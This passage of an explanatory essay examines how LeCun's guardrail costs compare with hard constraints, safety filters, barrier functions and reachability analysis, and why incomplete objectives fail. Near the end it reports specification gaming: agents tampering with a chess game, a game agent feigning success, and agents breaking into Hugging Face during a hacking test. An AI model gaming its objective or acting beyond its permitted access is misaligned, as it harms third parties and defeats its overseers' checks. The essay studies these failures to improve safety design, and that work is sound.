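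No weight fixed in advance is therefore safe for every task unless something limits how much a task can gain from a violation. Designers could impose such a limit by scoring every task from 0 to 100. If they also counted every violation as at least 1, a weight of 101 would rule out any plan certain to break the guardrail, as long as a permitted plan existed and the world model predicted the violation.

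This looks like the simplest repair to LeCun's sum, but the limit has to cover everything else in the total, including curiosity, praise and whatever the trainable critic has learned. A score capped at 100 is also the same for all sufficiently bad results, so a robot already late enough to score 100 would have no reason to hurry.

LeCun's wish for smooth, differentiable costs creates a further difficulty. The exact penalty is exact only because it has a kink at the boundary of the rule. Designers often prefer a squared penalty, w·(1 − x)², which is smooth. The best distance is then 1 − c/(2w). With c at 10, the robot passes at 95 centimetres when w is 100 and at 99.5 when w is 1,000. No finite weight makes it keep the full metre, because a squared penalty is almost zero for a tiny violation. This hardly matters for distances, since the designer can ask for 1.1 metres and accept a little less.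 Adding a margin would be harder for a guardrail without a natural one, such as a rule against revealing a password.

### Very large weights

If a designer makes the weight so large that no task could ever outweigh it, the robot will stay at its charger for nearly every errand, because almost every plan carries some risk. Suppose w is 100 million and the detour, the safest route to the cup, has a one in a million chance of ending in a collision with the toddler. That risk adds 100 to the cost of the detour, bringing it to 110. Staying at the charger is ten times less risky, since the toddler might still run into the robot, and costs 26, with 10 for the risk and 16 for the unfetched cup. The robot therefore stays. With an infinite weight, every plan with any risk has an infinite cost, and the planner can't rank them.

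A huge weight can make a robot do too much, which is more dangerous than making it useless by never moving. If the guardrail counts the toddler's injuries whatever their cause, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth 100 at this weight, far more than the cup, so the robot has a good reason to keep the child in a playpen all day. Designers could count only injuries that the robot causes, but then it would have no reason to help a toddler who was about to fall downstairs.

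Guardrails can also conflict. Suppose a toddler is about to fall down the stairs, and a robot can prevent the fall only by grabbing the child. One guardrail penalizes coming within arm's reach of people, with a weight of 50, and another penalizes injuries, with a weight of 5,000. The planner grabs the child, which seems right. If the toddler is only running on a carpet, with a one in a thousand chance of injury, the expected injury penalty is 5, less than the penalty of 50 for coming within reach. The robot therefore keeps its distance, which also seems right.

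If both weights are infinite, every plan at the stairs has the same infinite cost. If both guardrails are hard constraints, no plan is left, and the robot does whatever its programmers chose for that case, probably stopping. With finite weights, the planner always has a best available plan, which is a good reason for engineers to keep finite penalties even for rules they would like to be absolute.

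Planning in levels adds another source of conflict, because LeCun's slides place guardrails at every level. On the way to Paris, the upper level might set the goal of reaching the airport in 40 minutes, and the lower level might have no way to meet it except a speeding taxi. With a penalty, the taxi speeds if the penalty for missing the goal is larger than the penalty for speeding. With a constraint, the upper level would have to detect that its goal was impossible and choose a later flight.

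Large weights also make the search harder. LeCun's preferred planner follows the slope of the cost, but a constant penalty of 50 within arm's reach has no slope except a sudden jump at the edge, so a robot already beside the toddler gets no information about which way to move. Designers can make the penalty rise as the robot comes closer, but a huge weight then makes the slope very steep. With a squared penalty and a weight of a million, the planner must adjust the route in tiny steps, because larger ones would overshoot the boundary by more each time. If the task cost falls by 1 per metre, each step moves the route about a millionth of a metre, so shifting it by a metre takes about a million steps, each of which requires running the world model again. Specialists avoid this by raising the weight gradually or by having the software adjust it for each problem, but with the second method the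 designers no longer fix the weight.

### Ordered objectives and probability limits

Designers could avoid weights by ranking the objectives. The planner would compare plans on the guardrail first and use the task cost only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The warehouse robot would take the long aisle whether violating the guardrail lowered the task cost by 400 or 4 million.

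Ranking plans lexicographically, first by guardrail violation and then by task cost, would require a change to LeCun's cost module, which outputs a single number. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single number can represent a lexicographic order over two continuously varying quantities. The planner would need two numbers for each plan and would have to search in two stages, first finding the lowest achievable violation and then the lowest task cost among the plans that achieve it.

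Ranking works well when many plans tie at zero violations. If the guardrail measures the probability of harm, exact ties are rare, and a robot that always prefers a risk of 10 in a million to a risk of 11 behaves much like one with an infinite weight. Ranking also makes conflicts among guardrails harder to handle. A robot that ranks distance from people above injury lets the toddler fall downstairs, while one that ranks injury first grabs the toddler even on the carpet. The weights of 50 and 5,000 gave the sensible answer in both cases, but neither ranking does.

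The obvious remedy is to treat all sufficiently small risks as equal by limiting the probability of a violation. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced this method, chance-constrained programming, in 1959. The planner minimizes the average task cost among plans whose probability of a violation is at most δ. With δ at one in 10,000, the robot can fetch the cup by any route within that limit, but it cannot exceed the limit to reduce the task cost.

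Under such a limit, a bruise counts the same as a death unless designers set a separate limit for each. The limit also doesn't reward the planner for reducing risk further, so the planner may use all of the permitted risk to save a second or two. The risk also adds up across errands. A robot that ran 20 errands a day, each at the full permitted risk of one in 10,000, would have about a 52 percent chance of at least one violation in a year.

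Estimating such small probabilities takes a lot of computation. Sampling n possible futures without finding a violation shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the probability is below about 3/n, so checking one plan against the limit by plain sampling takes about 30,000 futures. The estimate also covers only violations that the world model can predict. It is probably best to combine limits for grave harms with weighted penalties for everything else, but designers would then have to decide which harms are grave.

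### Which one LeCun means

LeCun's formulas and definitions mostly support the penalty reading. His 2022 formula is a weighted sum, LeCun (2023) still made guardrails part of the objective, and the 2025 seminar slides label them "guardrail costs". Another slide in the 2025 deck applies the same scheme to physics experiments, but lists "Constraints: that the trajectory must satisfy" instead of guardrails. So he does use the language of constraints, but in this deck he used it for physics, not safety.

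When LeCun speaks to a general audience, he tends to describe guardrails as constraints rather than weighted penalties, as in the phrase "subject to guardrails" that Crest Africa quoted. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he was asked about HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He described the danger as giving a machine an objective without constraints such as not killing people.

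His 2022 paper uses "reasoning" to mean "constraint satisfaction (or energy minimization)", treating the two as interchangeable. Formally they can be, since a constraint is a cost term that equals zero when a plan complies and infinity when it doesn't. But an infinite term gives the planner no slope to follow, and changing its weight has no effect, so this reading fits badly with the rest of the 2022 design. The slides are vaguer, describing the planner as minimizing "the objectives" without specifying that it adds them together, so it could rank them instead. They also leave open whether the planner considers the average case or the worst case. The warehouse robot would take the short aisle if it planned for the average case and refuse it if it planned for the worst.

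*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, lists goals, constraints and budgets as separate parts of an agent's specification, and divides the constraints into hard and soft. LeCun could label his guardrails the same way. Not running people over would be a hard constraint, and not swinging an arm near them perhaps a soft one. In the 2022 formulas only the weights can express that difference, and the configurator can change them from one task to the next.

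## Hard constraints and safety filters in control engineering

Control engineers have long kept rules separate from the costs a planner minimizes. By the 1980s, engineers at oil refineries were using model predictive control with explicit limits on temperatures and pressures, which the planner could not exceed to increase output. Later engineers built the strongest existing version of LeCun's idea, because under certain conditions they can prove that a machine will never break its rules. The example of a car braking for an obstacle shows how these proofs work and how they fail.

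### Planning with constraints

In constrained model predictive control, the planner solves this problem at every step:

minimise Σ c(s[t], a[t]), summed over t = 0 to N − 1

subject to:

- s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])
- s[t] ∈ S and a[t] ∈ A
- s[N] ∈ S_end

N is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and c is the task cost. S contains the states the designers allow, such as states where the car has not hit anything. A contains the actions the machine can carry out, such as braking no harder than its tyres permit. S_end, the terminal safe set, contains only states from which a simple, known controller can obey the rules for ever, such as a car standing still with its brakes on.

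Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 m and four seconds to stop. Without the terminal set, a planner that plans only one second ahead can hold 20 m/s until the obstacle is 20 m away, because until then holding that speed causes no collision within the second. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. If every plan must end at a standstill, the planner has to plan at least four seconds ahead, and it will never let the car reach a position from which it cannot stop.

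This works because of a property engineers call recursive feasibility, which means that if the planner has a valid plan now, it will also have one at the next step. Suppose the car takes the first action of a valid plan. The remaining N − 1 actions still satisfy every rule and end in the terminal set. Adding one action from the terminal controller, in this case keeping the brakes on, gives a valid plan of full length. The planner can use this plan if it finds no better one. The same argument applies at every later step, so a planner that starts with a valid plan will always have one.

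The argument assumes the predictions are exactly right. If a child runs out 15 m ahead, the old plan no longer works and there may be no valid replacement. LeCun's slides apply guardrails to every predicted state up to the horizon but put no safety condition on where a plan may end. Adding one would be a small change to the diagram and would prevent the short-sighted car's mistake, provided someone could define a safe stopping point for the agent.

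### Checking another controller's actions

Engineers can also leave the planner as it is and check its output. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe a safety filter as having three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback policy that can always keep it safe, and a rule for replacing actions that fail the check.

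Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) built a safety filter from constrained model predictive control in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*.

1. Any controller, such as a learned policy or a human driver, proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a backup plan of N steps that obeys every limit, stays where the model is reliable, and ends in a terminal safe set.
3. Among these plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal. If some valid plan starts with the proposed action itself, the proposal goes through unchanged.
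4. The machine carries out that first action, and the filter keeps the rest of the plan.
5. If the search fails at the next step, the filter tries again with a plan one step shorter. The rest of the old plan is a solution, so this search cannot fail.
6. If the searches keep failing, the plan gets shorter until the machine is in the terminal set, where a simpler controller takes over.

The filter has no task cost. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that keeping a system safe is generally an easier problem than controlling it well, and that engineers can reuse one filter with many controllers. This would be useful in LeCun's design, where the reactive policy (Mode-1) acts without evaluating the guardrail costs. A filter could check each of its actions, although the search for a backup plan would take some of the time that Mode-1 saves.

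### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search for a backup plan with one inequality. The designer needs a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, h can be the distance to spare after an emergency stop:

h(s) = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking deceleration. At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 60 − 40 = 20 m. In the version for machines that act in discrete steps, which appears in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), every action must satisfy

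h(s[t+1]) ≥ (1 − g) h(s[t]), with 0 < g ≤ 1

The spare distance may therefore shrink by at most the fraction g in one step. If h is zero or more now, so is the right-hand side, and h will be zero or more at the next step and every step after it. A small g makes the car start braking early and gently, while g = 1 allows it to use up all the spare distance and then brake hard. The table gives the least braking the condition permits for a car at 20 m/s, with ten checks a second.

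| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Least braking, g = 0.2 | Least braking, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | none | none |
| 48 m | 8 m | 1.0 m/s² | none |
| 45 m | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | none |
| 41 m | 1 m | 4.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use the continuous-time form of the condition and choose, from the actions that satisfy it, the one closest to the proposed action. For a large class of machines, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. Engineers can also make the discrete-time form a constraint in the planner, as in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020).

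Finding a valid h is the hard part. The distance to the obstacle does not work, because h would still be 10 at 10 m and 20 m/s, when no amount of braking could prevent a crash. To avoid this, Ames and colleagues have the designer pick an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, simulate it from the current state, and take the smallest safety margin along the way as h. For the braking car, this gives exactly d − v²/(2b).

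In their cruise-control example, the minimum gap to the car ahead is a barrier condition that the controller must keep, while the driver's chosen speed is a soft goal that it can miss at a penalty. When the two conflict, the car slows down, however large the penalty. They demonstrated this on small wheeled robots following one another in a lane. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), by a team that includes Aaron Ames, later applied barrier functions to an F-16 jet.

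### Reachability

A barrier function built from one emergency manoeuvre may be too cautious, because a car that cannot stop in time might still be able to swerve. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis looks for the largest possible safe set by considering every manoeuvre. Let l(s) measure how far a state is from failure, with negative values for states that have already failed. The safety value of a state is

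V(s) = min { l(s), max over a of V(Pred(s, a)) }

V(s) is the machine's smallest margin from failure if it does its best from now on. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable. The states with negative V usually include many in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, when the car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, it is undamaged, but it is certain to crash if it can only brake.

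Reachability gives both a monitor and a fallback, because the action that maximises V is the safest one available. But V is hard to compute. With 50 grid points per dimension, a car model with five variables needs about 300 million points, and a model with ten variables needs about 10^17. In their tutorial, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend grid methods only for small systems with known equations. They recommend training a neural network to approximate V or h for systems with many variables, and reinforcement learning for systems that engineers can only run and observe. LeCun's agent, with a learned world model and a long list of numbers for its state, clearly belongs with the large systems, and the proof for V does not cover a trained approximation of it.

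### When the model is wrong

Suppose the car estimates its braking deceleration from data as 8 m/s², when the true figure is 5. It then computes a stopping distance of 400/16 = 25 m. At 30 m from the obstacle, it computes h as 5, so the filter classifies the car as safe, although the true value of h is −10. Even if the car braked fully at that moment, it would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. The filter may not intervene until 25 m, in which case the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The inequality, the search and the proof are all correct, but the deceleration estimate is wrong.

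The standard remedy is to plan for a range of models. If engineers know that the deceleration lies between 4.5 and 8 m/s², the filter can use 4.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 44.4 m and keeps the car safe for any true value in that range. The range of possible outcomes widens over the course of a plan. After two seconds of full braking, the car could have travelled anywhere between 24 and 31 m. Engineers call this band around the predicted path a tube, and the whole tube has to stay within the limits. Feedback slows the tube's growth because the controller corrects deviations as they appear.

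Wabersich and Zeilinger obtain the tube by tightening the limits a little more at each step of the plan, so longer plans leave less room when the model is uncertain. How much they tighten depends on the size of the model error and how quickly feedback can correct it. With the values from their test, a 20-step plan must end within about 62 percent of each limit, and a 58-step plan would have no room left.

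They also let the size of the error vary with the state and action. For each pair, a confidence map gives a set that should contain the true error, and the backup plan has to stay where that set is small. Their main theorem is that, for any amount of tightening, some admissible error is small enough that the system stays within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability, as long as the first search succeeds. If the model is too poor, the first search fails, and the engineers have to improve the model before they can start.

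To apply "at all times," the theorem needs a bound that holds at every step at once, because small risks add up over steps. At ten steps a second, a bound that holds at each step with probability 99.9 percent fails in under two minutes on average.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, which a learning algorithm had to swing from hanging to upright. The pendulum was not allowed to go more than 5 degrees past the top or more than 60 degrees the other way, and the algorithm had data only from around the hanging position. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in all, without breaking the limits, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, it broke the limits. But they chose the tightening by simulation rather than deriving it from a proven error bound. This is common practice, and it means that the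 guarantee depends on the simulations covering the conditions the machine later meets.

Suppose engineers test the braking car on dry roads, measure decelerations between 7 and 9 m/s², and adopt 7 as the worst case. The filter then allows 28.6 m for stopping. On the first wet road, where the deceleration is 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at almost 11 m/s. Because the bound is an estimate, the guarantee holds only if future roads resemble the test roads, which the filter cannot check.

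Small model errors need not be disastrous. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a weaker result for barrier functions in a learned representation. If model error can lower h by at most e in each step, the system stays where h ≥ −e/g. With e at half a metre, the car could overrun its safety line by up to 2.5 m if g is 0.2, but by only half a metre if g is 1. A smaller g allows gentler braking, which gives errors more time to add up. A designer who knew e could move the line back by the maximum overrun to compensate.

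Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions, such as errors outside the bound, can make a predictive filter fail because its search may then have no solution. They propose a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works. So penalties are useful even in a design built around hard constraints, once a constraint has failed.

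### Filters inside a world model

None of this explains how to write a constraint for a robot that sees only camera images. *SafeDreamer*, which Weidong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a world model and uses it to predict the results of sampled action sequences. It discards sequences whose predicted safety cost exceeds a budget and picks the best of the rest for the task. If too few sequences meet the budget, it minimises safety cost instead. Its developers reported almost no safety cost on a set of simulated robot tasks. The design is close to LeCun's, but with a budget instead of a weight. The simulator supplied the safety cost during training, so the experiments did not test whether a robot could learn the right cost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class SafeDreamer as a defence at the planning stage in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, and caution that accurate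 prediction alone does not make a world model safe. A model that predicts task rewards can treat two situations as identical even when they differ in the one detail that makes an action dangerous.

Andrea Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon University carries out reachability analysis inside a world model. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train the world model on recorded robot behaviour, including failures. People or a simulator label the observations that show a failure, and a small classifier learns to recognise failures in the model's state representation. Reinforcement learning then estimates V by trying out actions in the world model's predictions, so the robot does not have to fail in the real world while it learns. At run time the filter predicts the result of the next proposed action and overrides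 the action if V is too low.

They first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding a circular obstacle, a problem whose correct answer can be computed. The filter, which used images and the car's heading, wrongly classed 0.3 percent of states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. Out of 250 starting points where safety was possible, it kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for a filter trained on the car's true position and heading.

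Nakamura and colleagues compared a penalty with a filter on a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. They trained the arm's policy with a penalty for toppling the red blocks, trying a range of weights to get the best behaviour. The arm still toppled a block in 36 percent of 50 runs, because the policy had learned to go for the green block even when that meant toppling a red one. With the filter, the arm toppled a block in 20 percent of runs, and its success rate rose from 64 to 80 percent. An alternative filter, which blocks actions above a risk threshold, was very sensitive to the threshold chosen. At 0.1 the arm toppled a block in 28 percent of runs, and at 0.05 it did so in 22 percent but left 70 percent of runs unfinished. The sample is small, with 18 failures under the penalty and 10 with the first filter in 50 runs each, but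 the direction fits the theory.

They then tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. This test used DINO-WM, the world model that LeCun helped develop, with 1,300 recorded attempts, 150 of them deliberate spills. The filter made a policy trained to lift the bag by the wrong end spill sweets 63.6 percent less often, over 15 runs with the filter and 15 without. The filtered policy still spilled some in about a quarter of its runs, but all but one of those spills lost less than 5 percent of the bag, while the unfiltered policy often lost most of it. This is good evidence that a learned filter reduces harm that nobody could have written down as an equation. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfect solution would assure only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

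Errors in that representation can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When a simulated car's training data contained no right turns, the filter wrongly classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found the more dangerous, permissive error. Their simulated car drove into a region missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that it would jump back to a familiar, safe place.

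To address this problem, they train several predictors and measure how much the predictors disagree about the next state. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure and steers away from it. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-back data to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. The filter is very sensitive to this threshold. In one test, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95 to 43 percent.

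In a simulation where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, a policy trained with a soft penalty failed in 41 percent of 1,000 runs. The group's earlier filter lowered the failure rate to 30 percent. The new filter lowered it to 20 percent but left another 8 percent of runs unfinished. A version with a cruder measure of uncertainty lowered failures to 18 percent, but it left 28 percent of runs unfinished, so the arm completed the task less often than it did with no filter.

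Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for strange ones, but not on how often it mistakes strange situations for familiar ones, which is the error that causes accidents. Seo and colleagues say that their guarantee covers one component, not the whole system, and that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

### Language-model agents

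In October 2025 Bajcsy's group and researchers at Princeton applied the method to agents built on language models. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, object to guardrails that only classify text and refuse. An agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle will cause a crash. They define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and use reinforcement learning to train a small language model as both monitor and fallback. They reward the model only for staying away from failure.

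In the main experiment, the agent reads a written description of a road with obstacles and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. When the trained guardrail drove alone, it failed in 18.8 percent of runs. A comparable filter with access to the car's true position failed in 13.2 percent, which suggests that learning from text made performance only a little worse. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted to do the same job without training, failed in 59.4 percent. That comparison is a year old, and it set a specially trained model against one limited to minimal reasoning.

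The team also tested a text-based guardrail that checked only whether the next action would cause a failure. Even with a good recovery policy, it raised the success rate very little because, like the short-sighted car, it detected danger too late to recover.

Their shopping experiment gave an agent an overfull basket, a budget of $50 and time to remove five items. The trained guardrail got the total under budget for seven of eight starting baskets, and so did GPT-4o without any training. Eight baskets are too few to show much, and a spending limit is a very simple constraint.

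The most worrying result is that the monitor rejected the proposed action only 56 percent of the time when its own fallback was going to fail. Overestimating the fallback is the same error as overestimating a car's brakes. Pandya and colleagues also note that training needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, which does not exist for many of the jobs people want agents to do, and that each guardrail covers a fixed definition of failure.

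### What a guarantee needs

All these proofs need a defined failure set, a bound on the model's error and a fallback the machine can reach from wherever it is. The braking car can have all three, at least on roads its engineers have tested. It is much less clear which of them a general-purpose agent could have.

A robot could have a failure set for some harms. A programmer can define overspending or touching a person, and a classifier can learn from examples what a spill looks like. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid at run time by showing the robot an image, so the list need not be complete when the robot is sold. But the filter can protect only against failures that somebody has thought to define or show.

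The error bound seems the hardest condition to meet. Engineers can measure how far a model's predictions of a robot arm's motion drift over the next second. Nobody has a comparable bound for predictions of how a customer will react to an email or a market to an order, and a general-purpose agent has to predict such things many steps ahead. The planner's search would also tend to find the world model's errors, as it does those of a frozen kindness score.

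A fallback is often easier to arrange for software than for a vehicle. If a coding agent works on a copy of the files, restoring the original is a safe fallback from almost any state, whatever the agent's model predicted. A payment agent can hold transfers for a day before they become final. Designers could make agents much safer by letting them act unsupervised only where such a fallback exists. An agent that emails customers doesn't have one, because stopping it does not undo the emails it has already sent.

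## Lists of guardrails and the harms they leave out

LeCun's household guardrails, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, are short rules about physical danger. A robot could obey both rules while handing a kitchen knife, slowly and handle first, to a toddler who points at it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson use a robot handing a knife to a toddler as an example of a harm that existing safety standards don't cover, because the standards deal only with immediate harm on impact.

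A designer can add a rule against giving knives to children, but then also has to think of scissors, bleach and cigarette lighters. Rules about movements don't shorten the list much. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that the same pouring motion is safe over a mug and catastrophic over a child's hand.

Hand-written prohibitions are as brittle as the hand-programmed behaviour that LeCun rejects. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He meant this as a reason to build world models, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone can list a robot's possible harms in advance. A good world model doesn't solve this problem. It might correctly predict that a toddler will be cut if the robot hands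 over a knife, but if no term in the cost covers that action, the prediction adds nothing to the plan's total.

### What a missing term costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when a robot optimises an objective that leaves out some of what people care about. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise at once, and each has a minimum value. The robot's objective covers only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot keeps improving its objective until it reaches a maximum, or for ever if there is none.

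Suppose a household robot has 30 hours a week to divide between cleaning, cooking and keeping a grandmother company. The value to the family is the sum of the square roots of the hours, so the first hour of each activity is worth more than the tenth. An even split gives 3 × √10, or 9.49, the highest possible value. If the designers forget to include time with the grandmother in the robot's objective, it spends 15 hours cleaning, 15 cooking and none with her, and the value falls to 7.75.

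Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If the grandmother still had an hour, the robot could raise its score by spending that hour on cleaning, so its state would not be final. Adding a hard constraint on a listed item does not change this result. If the robot has to cook for at least ten hours and otherwise maximises cleaning, it cleans for 20 hours, cooks for ten and spends none with the grandmother, for a value of 7.63.

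In this example the loss is limited, because nobody can spend less than zero hours with her. The second theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. If the designers instead forgot the family's savings and the robot could borrow in the family's name, each loan would buy slightly better equipment and ingredients, raising the robot's score a little while the debt kept growing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any outcome, however bad, the robot will eventually produce a worse one if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any incomplete objective and any method of optimising it, provided, roughly, that changing the world without limit in any direction leads to something impossible or intolerable. Where that condition fails, they can construct an incomplete objective that the robot can pursue for ever while people's situation keeps returning to an acceptable level.

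The theorems apply less directly to LeCun's errands, such as fetching a cup, than to open-ended jobs. Once the cup arrives, the distance to it is zero and the robot has nothing left to gain, and fetching it need not use up anything the family values. But a robot told to keep the house as clean as possible never finishes, and neither does a trading agent told to make money.

Designers' omissions are also unlikely to be random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an online content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers leave out well-being. In the simulation, total value rises at first but ends below its starting level, whichever two of the four qualities the designers reward. Economists see the same problem in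 contracts, which never cover every eventuality.

### Why a stronger planner makes it worse

The grandmother example also shows why an incomplete objective can look fine for a long time. Suppose the family starts with four hours of cleaning, four of cooking and 22 of company, and the robot gradually finds ways to move hours into the jobs its objective counts.

| Cleaning | Cooking | Company | Robot's score | Value to the family |
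|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 4.00 | 8.69 |
| 7 | 7 | 16 | 5.29 | 9.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.32 | 9.49 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 6.93 | 9.38 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 | 7.48 | 8.90 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

A weak planner that finds only the first few changes makes the family better off. A stronger planner with the same objective goes past the best point and takes the last two hours, which harms the family more than all the earlier changes helped. The robot's score rises at every step, so designers who watch only the score would see steady improvement.

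Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2022 by training agents of different capability on the same faulty rewards. They varied network size and training length, among other things, in simulations including traffic control and epidemic management. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and worse on the true one, and sometimes the true result dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. In one traffic simulation, the reward was average speed and the real aim was short journeys. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast while other cars waited behind them.

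The same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran an experiment closer to planning. They had a language model write many answers and kept the one a learned scorer rated highest. As the number of answers grew, quality, measured by a separate standard, rose and then fell, much like the last column of the table. The fall came from errors in the scorer rather than a missing term, but the search found those errors in the same way.

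In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to win against a strong chess program, without mentioning tampering. Models trained to reason at length often tampered with the game by default, while the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work. This comparison is weaker evidence than Pan's because the newer models differed from the older ones in more than planning ability.

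Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems surprising their builders, 16 of them newly reported by the researchers involved. The cases include both welcome discoveries and loopholes. One video-game agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. The collection also describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large models can make these failures worse. They drew their cases from many fields but chose them for interest, so the collection doesn't show how often objectives fail in this way.

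The most serious recent case happened outside a game, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. LeCun was unworried. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a Spanish-language column about his interview with *Fortune*, reports his view that the agents did exactly what they were asked and that the sandboxes (isolated test environments) leaked and were horribly designed. Even if he is right about the sandboxes, agents that break into another company while doing exactly what they were asked are a good example of an incomplete objective.

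These agents were language models, and LeCun expects his architecture to be easier to control. But a list of guardrails can leave out harms whatever the architecture, and his agent is designed to search for the best plan the list allows.

### How much fits into exact rules

Some safety policies can be written as exact rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that use software tools for a fixed kind of job, such as airline bookings. They asked which of the agents' rules a programmer could enforce with ordinary code, which they call a symbolic guardrail. For example, the airline's policy bars the agent from cancelling a trip once the passenger has flown any part of it. A check in the booking system can refuse the cancellation, whatever the model proposes.

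On three sets of test tasks, ordinary code could enforce 74 percent of the requirements. Simple checks were enough for 95 percent of those, or about 70 percent of all the requirements. When the rules appeared only in the model's instructions, the agents broke ones that code could have enforced in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. The coded checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents learn from a refused action what was wrong and can then try something permitted.

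Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 also cut the share of runs with a rule violation from 52 to 20 percent on the airline benchmark and its companion tasks. More capable systems are therefore better at following the rules they are given, though they may also be better at finding gaps between those rules.

The 74 percent figure covers only written requirements, on benchmarks with unusually explicit policies. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61 percent stated no requirements. Another 24 percent gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. The few with checkable rules were all for agents with a narrow job.

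Narrow agents have a further advantage, because their designers in effect list what they may do instead of what they may not. An airline agent, for example, can use only the tools its designers provide. If the designers forget to permit an action, the customer has to phone the airline, but forgetting to forbid one could let the agent do harm. A list of permitted actions is harder to write for LeCun's household robot, because whether it should pour or pass something depends on who is nearby. Its designers could still list the places, tools and objects it may use, and leave out the knife drawer so that it doesn't hand anyone a knife.

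### Penalizing side effects

Designers might replace the list with one general term that penalizes changes the task doesn't require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the robot's score is then a real gain, though it may be small. If the family starts with one hour of cleaning, seven of cooking and 22 of company, the robot can only even out the cleaning and cooking. This raises the value from 8.34 to 8.69. The robot can't reach 9.49 because it would have to take hours from the grandmother, even though she has more than the family would choose.

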